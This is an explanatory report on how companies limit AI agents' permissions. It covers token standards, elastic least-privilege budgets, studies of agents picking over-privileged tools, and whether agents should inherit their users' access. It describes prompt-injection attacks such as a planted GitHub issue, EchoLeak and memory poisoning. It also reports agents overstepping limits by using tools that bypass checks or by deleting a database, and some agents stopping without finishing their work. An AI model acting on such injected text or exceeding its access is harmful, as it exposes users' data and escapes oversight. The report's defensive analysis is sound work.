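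Someone has to enforce this, because an agent that passes on work could otherwise pass on its whole token. According to Zhou and Zhang, some designs use tokens called macaroons. A holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. The cryptography guarantees that the permissions don't grow, but not that the restrictions are the right ones. In some systems a language model chooses the restrictions, so the checking agent could still get more access than it needs.

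Ordinary token exchange offers a weaker guarantee. The nested "act" fields name every agent in the chain, but Jones and colleagues say a service must not use the earlier names to decide on access. If the company distrusts the agent that started the chain, the sales application can't refuse a request on that ground, so the authorization server would have to refuse the exchange.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange has no common rules for validating a chain of actors, and they propose six ways to record one. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent who acts for whom across token types. Products from two vendors may therefore record the same chain differently, which makes it harder to enforce rules or investigate an incident that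 involves both.

Ibrahim and Li propose relying less on the contents of tokens, which do not change after issue. Their system records each delegation as a relation between a user and an agent, or between two agents, and checks that record at each access request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company network. They measured the system's speed on large artificial sets of permissions, so its performance in a working company is still unknown.

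Agents can misunderstand a task even when their permissions are set correctly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that small mismatches of intent can spread as one agent passes work to another and each complies without questioning the request. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and query them or ask a person. If Dana wants net sales but her agent asks the checker to confirm gross sales, the checker could approve the wrong figures without exceeding its permissions.

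### Drafts and adopted standards

Token exchange is an adopted standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF also hosts Internet-Drafts, working documents that their writers may change or abandon. Several drafts about agents have names that sound more settled than the drafts are.

The most prominent proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Its July text, published by the IETF (2026), sets out a framework for using existing standards with agents and finding gaps in those standards. OpenAI's August guide still described it as an individual draft. By September, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft under a new name. This means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the IETF has not approved it as a standard.

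The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth 2.1 for authorization. Zhou and Zhang say its authorization rules cover how the two sides authenticate but provide only coarse scopes. Ibrahim and Li add that OAuth 2.1 improves some protections but leaves delegation and scopes unchanged. An optional extension for company-managed authorization lets the company's identity provider, rather than the employee at a consent screen, decide which tool servers the employee's application may use. Each tool server still defines its own scopes, so central control does not by itself make them narrower.

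OpenAI cites the AI Agent Standards Initiative at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also cites CAISI's summary of public responses about agent security. CAISI is NIST's centre for AI standards. Collecting responses is preparatory work that doesn't give companies a way to build a token.

| Work | Subject | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Trading one token for another | Adopted IETF standard |
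| Kasselman and colleagues | Applying existing standards to agents | Draft adopted by a working group |
| McGuinness | Recording who acts for whom | Individual draft |
| Prasad and colleagues | Validating a chain of agents | Draft |
| MCP authorization | Connecting agents to tool servers | Part of the protocol, with company management as an extension |
| NIST initiative | Standards for agents | Preparatory work |

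A company can start issuing narrow tokens today, but it has to write its own rules for how narrow they should be. If it also wants to track a task across several vendors' agents, it will probably have to adapt its system once the drafts are final.

### Choosing the limits for a task

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) use GitHub to show why people keep broad tokens. In their example, a developer gives a coding agent a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools and access to that repository.

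The extra access is dangerous because strangers can write issues in public repositories. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in an issue led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the developer's next task, fixing a failed build, needs permission to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Creating a new token by hand for each task is tedious, so the developer has a good reason to keep the broad one.

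People leave permissions too broad even for programs that do the same thing every time. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis that found accounts used only 1 percent of their cloud permissions. If people don't narrow permissions for a fixed script, they are unlikely to do it by hand for an agent whose needs change with every request. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the choice of permissions.

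Progent, a system from 2025, applies rules to an agent's tool calls and their details. A rule for Dana's report could permit the mail tool only when the recipient is Alice. Progent can narrow these rules automatically as the agent works but needs approval to expand them, which follows the same reasoning as fail-safe defaults.

According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope, also from 2025, selects permissions that cover the steps in the agent's plan, then passes the agent's requests to the service without giving the agent a reusable credential. A malicious document therefore could not make the agent reveal one. However, the permissions are only as narrow as the plan. If the agent plans to download the whole customer database to find one phone number, the permissions will cover the whole database.

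### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent start with a small baseline of access and request temporary additions as it works, within an envelope that its owner has approved in advance. A ceiling set by the company's security staff forbids some operations and combinations altogether. The main forbidden combination, which resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things in the same session.

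Borrowed access expires, and it costs units from a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more, with illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost also rises as the session gets closer to the forbidden combination:

cost per minute = s × total weight of the borrowed permissions, where s = 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three parts and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third part.

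In their example, an agent has to fix a failed build in a public repository. Its baseline includes reading public issues, which are untrusted input, so s starts at 1.5. The agent borrows read access to the code, which costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then borrows write access. Writing to a public repository is a way to send data out, so s rises to 3 and the cost to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units. A small surcharge for repeated requests makes it 14. After another six minutes, the agent has pushed the repair and returns both permissions:

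6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have paid 240 units and had write access for more than three times as long.

The example also includes an attack in which a planted issue contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing anything, because its session contains untrusted input and sensitive data. This restriction remains after the agent gives up its access, since it may still have the code in its context.

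Parkinson and colleagues present this as a concept. They chose the numbers for illustration and warn against treating their short simulation as an experimental result. Their guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the system that issues its credentials. A forgotten token in a project file, like the one at PocketOS, would break that assumption. The restrictions would also block some legitimate work, so a developer who wants to move private code into a public repository would need an exception from the owner.

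### When agents choose the more powerful tool

The budget is meant to influence the agent's choices as well as limit them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 6 of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools in more than 30 percent of cases, which indicates that agents need some such influence. The original study, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), shows that this figure should be interpreted with some care.

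In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone. In one example, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

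The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a case against the agent if it used a powerful tool within five turns while an ordinary one remained untried. The rates ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer. The second-highest rate, 55.9 percent, also came from a small model. GPT-5.2's rate was 9.7 percent. The figure of 6 out of 11 therefore depends on which models were tested, and a company using one of the better ones would expect much less of this behaviour.

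GPT-5.2 mostly chose powerful tools because of errors with ordinary ones. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful credential after hitting an obstacle. *FORTIS* (2026) found two other causes: models used a broad tool instead of using a narrow one several times, and they treated a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool.

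Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce how often models chose over-privileged tools. In one small model, training against harmful requests cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the rate of choosing over-privileged tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to about 27 percent.

The follow-up by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the model how powerful each tool is. They ran the same tasks on eight models and added a short label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". In some runs they also instructed the model to prefer the least privilege. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, were as follows:

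| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, though it could have succeeded by calling an ordinary tool again. The original study's measure does not count this delayed use, so it understates how often agents use powerful tools unnecessarily. Labels and instruction together worked much better, but the model still used a powerful tool in two cases out of five.

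Caution can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without extra guidance it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but would leave Dana without a report. The instruction, which includes advice to retry, raised completion to 32 percent.

All these tests used simulated tools, and it is unusual for one task to have six interchangeable tools. The results still support limiting credentials as well as training models. If Dana's agent has no token for writing to the employee database, it can't write there, however it reacts to an error.

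### The plan is unknown when access is granted

An agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started. Dana's agent might open the sales records and find that refunds are in another system. If the initial grant covers only the sales records, the agent must stop and ask for more access, but a grant that covers every system that might contain a relevant figure is no longer narrow. Zhou and Zhang say the initial grant has to support useful discovery while limiting what the agent can do with the results.

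OpenAI recommends that the agent pause and request a decision instead of silently gaining access. Pausing protects the company but brings back the approval prompts that people tend to accept without reading. An envelope of preapproved permissions reduces the number of prompts. For example, the company could let reporting agents add read access to any of five finance systems without asking, but require approval to send data anywhere new. Read access still carries risk, but this would save Dana's attention for the step that can put a copy of the data beyond the company's reach.

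### Services with only coarse scopes

A company can restrict a token only as far as the service that accepts it allows. Railway did not offer a domain-only token, so PocketOS could not have created one even with a better login system. GitHub, by contrast, can issue applications a token that expires after an hour and works only for named repositories and permissions.

A company can put an intermediary in front of an older service. The intermediary keeps the broad credential and forwards only the requests that fit the task. To do this, it must distinguish between operations such as a domain change and a deletion. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that translate an application's operations into the permissions they require, but someone has to build and update that translation for each application. The agent must also have no other way to reach the service. An intermediary that holds credentials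 for hundreds of employees is also an attractive target, as Context.ai and Drift were.

### A narrow token used for the wrong purpose

Dana's agent is allowed to read last quarter's sales records and email Alice. Those two permissions also let it send Alice the complete records, with every customer's name, even if Dana wanted to send only one page of totals. Limiting whom the agent can email doesn't prevent this, because Alice is the correct recipient. The company also needs to check the content, for example by using labels that follow the data.

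Some wrong uses would pass that check too. The agent could send the correct summary to Alice a day before the two companies sign their agreement. Shajari observes that an employee with every necessary permission may still hold back because the circumstances call for restraint. Companies can turn some of that restraint into rules, such as a required approval before the first report to a new partner, but only for situations that somebody has thought of.

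### Revoking a credential and stopping an agent

Suppose Dana realises that the report is wrong and an administrator revokes the agent's access. OpenAI warns that revoking an agent's access and stopping its program are separate operations. If the administrator revokes a token but leaves the program running, the agent can continue with the data it has already read and any other credentials it can find. If the administrator only stops the program, the agent's tokens may remain valid, and a second agent may still be using one.

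In token exchange, the new token has no lasting link to the one the agent traded for it, so revoking Dana's token does not necessarily cancel the tokens issued from it. Jones and colleagues leave it to each system to pass the revocation on. Short token lifetimes limit the problem. In their examples, one token lasts a minute and others last an hour. With one-minute tokens, the agent has to keep returning to the authorization server, and all its work stops if that server fails.

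Work already in a queue can outlast both the agent and its token. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting for another program to submit it when the system reduces the agent's trading limit. If the program relies on the earlier approval, it will carry out a trade that the agent could no longer request. To prevent this, Shajari's system puts a version number on the agent's authority and on each approval. In the example, reducing the limit changes the authority's version from 41 to 42, so a check at execution rejects the order approved under version 41.

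| What the administrator does | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent's program | Further steps by that agent | Other agents, queued work and unexpired tokens |
| Revokes Dana's original token | New exchanges that use it | Tokens already issued from it |
| Revokes the task's tokens | New requests, once every service knows | Requests in progress and queued work |
| Has services check again before acting | Queued work that nobody still permits | Effects already complete |

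The administrator therefore needs a list of the tokens, agents and queued actions that belong to the task. The log that OpenAI recommends could supply much of this if each task has its own identifier. The administrator could then cancel the email to Alice and leave Dana's other agents running. If there is no such list, the quickest safe choice may be to disable all of Dana's agents, or even her account, while someone finds out what is still active.

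## Should an agent have everything its user has?

Narrow credentials take work to set up, and some services don't offer them. A company can avoid that work by letting each agent inherit its user's permissions, as half of the organisations in Delinea's research do. The argument for inheritance runs as follows:

1. The company has already decided what each employee may do.
2. An agent with inherited permissions can do only what its user could do.
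3. The agent therefore adds no new authority, and the company needs no new rules for it.

### What inheritance does well

If an agent has the same permissions as its user, the company keeps one set of rules for both. When an employee moves from sales to marketing, an administrator changes her role, and her agent's access changes with it. An agent with its own account needs an entry in every system it uses, and somebody has to delete those entries later. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey by a security software vendor, found that companies had paused or abandoned 31 percent of their agent projects. Many of those agents still had credentials for real systems.

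Inheritance also avoids a known weakness of shared agents, which is that they can access more than the person asking the question. Google uses inheritance in Chrome, where the agent gets its user's access and export rules.

The agent may also need access as broad as its user's. Companies give employees wide access to avoid blocking their work, and an agent that does part of the same job will sometimes need access unexpectedly, as employees do. If refunds turn out to be in a second system, an agent with Dana's permissions can look there without waiting for someone to grant access.

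### Permissions that employees don't use

Companies have decided less about their employees' access than the argument assumes. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the security company Cyera, found that workers used only 4 percent of their permissions over 90 days. The study covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso sells software that narrows agents' permissions, and Cyera sells software that controls which data a company's AI tools can reach, so both benefit if companies worry about unused permissions.

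The study counts a permission as one action on one type of thing, such as editing sales opportunities. Opening one opportunity out of 500 counts as full use of the permission to view them. An earlier edition of the report gives the example of a sales operations manager with eight permissions, including deleting and exporting opportunities. In 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits three, so she has used two of her eight permissions, or 25 percent. Oso and Cyera counted individual records separately, and found that workers opened 9 percent of the sensitive data they could reach.

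Much of the 96 percent seems to come from people who never open the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the period. Those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the headline. If every worker held the same number of permissions, the share used would be

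0.04 × 0.17 = 0.0068, or about 0.7 percent

rather than 4 percent, and neither company explains the difference. For an employee who gives an agent work in a familiar application, 17 percent is the more useful number. The unopened accounts matter too, because an agent with all of its user's permissions could use applications the employee has forgotten about.

An unused permission may still be necessary. An accountant who closes the books every January does not use the year-end permissions between April and June, and a 90-day count cannot distinguish these from permissions someone granted for an old project and never removed. The clearest sign of real excess is in Cyera's separate analysis of Salesforce, which found that most organisations had made about 5 percent of users administrators, but several had made nearly 30 percent administrators.

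Oso and Cyera measured what people did, not what agents did, and Oso labels its picture of an agent reading everything within seconds as illustrative. Some press accounts go further than the study. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* says that agents can use all the permissions they inherit, "and do", and a contributor to SC Media misreported the 96 percent as a share of employees. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, argues in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that the average company is almost certainly worse, which is plausible but untested, because the companies in the sample already invest in access security.

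A defender of inheritance can reply that companies should remove excess permissions from employees and agents alike. Cyera says nobody would notice losing access they never use, and the cleanup would be worthwhile even in a company without agents. But employees would keep the permissions they use every day, such as those for paying suppliers and writing to customers, and an agent can misuse those too.

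### Speed and combinations of permissions

An agent with its user's permissions can open the same customer records as the user, but it can get through far more of them. In another of Oso's examples, each of the 200 people on a customer support team can open 50,000 records, and together they open 4,000 in 90 days. If one employee spent a minute on each record, reading all 50,000 would take 833 hours, or almost 21 working weeks. Nobody had time to read them all, so the company never had to decide whether one person should.

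That speed is also a reason to use an agent. A manager may want to know how many customers have complained about the same fault, which may require reading every record. A company could let the agent read a few hundred records freely and require approval for more. The approver could then allow the survey of complaints but stop an agent from downloading the whole database to find one phone number.

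Agents can also reach things through one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives the case of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another party's access to it. A review that checks each agent's permissions separately could miss this. Parisel proposes mapping which agents might influence each other. Two agents qualify if they can exchange messages, or if one can write to something the other reads. The company then examines the pairs whose permissions are far apart in its structure, using the distance

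d = F ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit of the company that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a factor from 1 to 2 for their sensitivity. Suppose F is 1.75. The smallest unit that contains both a sales record and a finance payment is the whole company, so d = 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875. For two resources within the sales department, d = 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.22. If the company sets its threshold at 0.5, it would examine a sales agent that can message a payments agent but ignore two agents that work only in sales.

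Parisel offers no data from a working company, and a link on the map means only that influence is possible. The idea still shows a gap in the case for inheritance. Dana can't pay an invoice, but she can ask a colleague in finance to pay one, and the colleague may ask why. If her agent sends the same request to the colleague's agent, there may be no person involved to question it.

### Instructions from outsiders and unstated purposes

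The company trusts Dana with the sales records, but it doesn't trust everyone who can email her. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, an outsider could exploit the recipient's access to internal files by sending an email. Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but each person has to be fooled separately, while a hidden instruction that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on others running the same model.

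Inheriting permissions can also fail without an attacker, because a permission states what someone may do but not why. Suppose the invoice agent that tried to renew a document-signing subscription had inherited the permissions of an accounts clerk who may pay that supplier up to a certain amount. OpenAI points out that permitting each part of a payment is different from authorising the contract behind it. The clerk's role did not need a rule about contracts because a clerk would habitually have taken the renewal to a manager, but the agent would not inherit that habit.

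The intersection rule would block the renewal only if the payment system could distinguish a renewal from an ordinary invoice. If both use the same payment command, a narrower token doesn't help. The company could instead allow only payments that match an existing purchase order and send the rest to a person. That would stop the renewal, because nobody had ordered it.

Matt Cooke, a strategist at the security vendor Proofpoint, calls the general problem semantic privilege escalation. In his example, an employee asks an agent to "organize customer communications", and the agent emails confidential prices to the wrong contact or writes to a whole distribution list. In *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security*, Cooke concludes that a control must weigh an action's purpose and likely effect as well as whether it is permitted. The Kiro outage at Amazon may be another example,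 since the engineer's role allowed the reported deletion.

An agent with its user's permissions can perform only the operations that the user may perform. The company still needs new rules, because it chose those permissions for someone who works slowly, notices odd requests and knows what the job is for.

### How far an agent resembles an intern

The advice to treat agents like interns is a reason not to give an agent all of its user's permissions, since a sensible manager doesn't give an intern the manager's own login. The comparison is right about limited trust. A new intern gets access to a few systems, does work that somebody checks, and has a manager who answers for the result. All three arrangements are reasonable when a company starts using an agent.

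An agent is harder to supervise than an intern. A manager can check on an intern during the afternoon, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. An employee can also start thirty agents at once, which is too many for one person to watch closely. If they are copies of one agent, they may all misread the instructions in the same way, whereas thirty interns would make different mistakes, and one might notice that the instructions were wrong.

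Interns also have something to lose. Neray says that people "don't want to get fired", and an intern who leaks a client's plans may lose a reference and a career. An agent faces no such consequence, so a company can deter only the people who set it up and use it.

An intern who is corrected for telling a supplier about an unannounced coffee machine will probably remember the correction next week. An agent may start its next task without the correction unless someone has saved it, and in OpenClaw a malicious message could alter such saved instructions. An agent's good record is also a less reliable guide to its future behavior than an intern's, because the vendor may have replaced the agent's model by next month.

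The hardest difference to manage is that an agent may not know when to ask, as a clerk would about the subscription renewal. Agents do sometimes stop, and in simulated tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reported errors instead of using a more powerful tool. But a company can't count on an agent to recognise every time a person would hesitate, and if the agent asks about everything, people stop reading its questions.

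A company can also control an agent in ways that would be impractical with an intern. It can test the agent on a thousand invented invoices before giving it a real one, record every step the agent takes, and block it from all but two outside addresses.

### What the productivity studies measure

Broad permissions might still be worth the risk if they made agents much more useful. Two large studies of software developers suggest how much AI tools add to output and what limits the gain.

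*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

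Some of that rise had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods compared AI users only with developers who had not yet started. They gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

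Human review did not keep up, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but that measure does not capture outages or code that is hard to maintain.

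In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With every type of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers saved 180 percent more sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

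Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at later stages, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more AI output is a poor replacement for that work. A simple version of their model has one stage and gives code and human effort equal weight. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output becomes

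(½ × 2⁻³ + ½ × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

times as large. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26 percent.

Both sides can use this result, because the work that limits output includes reviewing, merging and releasing changes, where companies also apply controls. Supporters of broad permissions could argue that agents should merge and release their own code. Opponents could reply that a company loses little by restricting agents, since faster agents mostly lengthen the queue for reviewers.

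The studies can't settle the question because neither compared agents with different permissions. The measured gains might have been the same with narrow credentials, or much smaller. The study by He and colleagues covered one company, which placed no limits on its developers' use of AI tools. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies write for their own use, and neither study covers other office work. A direct test would randomly give similar teams agents with either inherited or task-limited permissions, then compare finished work, time spent waiting for access, and incidents.

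### Approval has already become rarer

Many companies have given agents more freedom without such evidence. In October 2026 the security vendor Illumio reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70 percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. That figure doesn't separate minor actions, such as sorting support tickets, from serious ones, such as paying suppliers. But roughly three in ten would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

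In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents claimed they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest would have particular trouble auditing an agent that inherits an employee's permissions, because an application's log may list only the employee's name.

Only a quarter of respondents said that explicitly defining permitted actions was one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says this is because it is hard to know in advance what a new agent needs. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he says, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio sells software that limits which systems on a network can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies decide that agents need fixed limits. In a survey by Cequence, 94 percent of IT and security leaders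 were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent gave agents least-privilege access.

Business managers also want faster approvals. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 of them at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Eighty-seven percent said AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91 percent of that group said their company's approach to approving and monitoring AI needs to be more effective. A policy that only adds sign-offs would therefore satisfy few of them.

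### Four policies and who answers for them

OpenAI says that the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for what it does. That leaves open who inside a company should be responsible. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for the limits on the agent and the means of stopping it. Under each of the four main policies, a different person is best placed to prevent a mistake.

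**Full inheritance** suits an assistant that finds and summarises information for one employee, who reads the result before anything else happens. It also suits a small company with nobody to maintain a second set of permissions. Because the log shows the employee's name, the employee appears to be accountable for what the agent does. Holding them accountable is fair if they could see the agent's steps and stop them, but not if the agent worked overnight and chose an action they would never have considered. The company should therefore at least record which actions were the agent's.

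**A separate agent identity** works best for an agent that serves a whole team or runs on a schedule, such as one that matches invoices every night. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists clear separation between agents and people among the capabilities companies most want. The agent's account needs a named owner who answers for its routine work. The services it uses must also check the rights of whoever makes a request, or people could use the agent to get around limits on their own access.

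The people who approve agents may not be the ones held responsible for incidents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5 percent of agent deployments, and heads of security only 15.8 percent. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a separate survey by the vendor Trellix, in which 69 percent of 600 heads of security worried about their own liability for insider incidents. A company can avoid this mismatch by naming the agent's owner before the agent starts work.

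**Starting with narrow access and widening it on evidence** lets the company learn from logs what an agent needs. Oso recommends starting with read-only access and adding one connected application at a time. Whoever approves each extension is accountable for it and should keep the evidence. That evidence has to be substantial, because an agent that handles 300 invoices without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 1 percent (3 ÷ 300, by a common statistical rule). At 10,000 invoices a month, that would mean about 100 errors a month. The company also learns little from ordinary invoices about how the agent would respond to an attack. It should repeat the tests when the model changes.

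**Requiring approval only for consequential actions** lets the agent do reversible work without interruption. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53 percent of organisations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. A company can decide where to require approval by looking at what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone else has to decide. That outcome is a bad draft for an agent that only drafts emails, but 50,000 bad emails for one that can write to the whole customer list.

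The approver is accountable for the action, but only in name if they have no time to read the request. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The list of consequential actions also has to suit the job. Cooke's list includes external communications, which would make sense for a finance agent but would flood a customer support team with approval requests.

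A company should combine these policies for most agents that can change or send things. The user's permissions make a good upper limit, because no agent should do for Dana what Dana may not do. Within that limit, the agent should have its own identity in the log and start with only the access its task needs. The company can then require approval only for new commitments, new recipients and irreversible deletions. The invoice agent could pay ordinary invoices without approval and without access to the salary records, while the subscription renewal would go to a manager with the authority to sign contracts.
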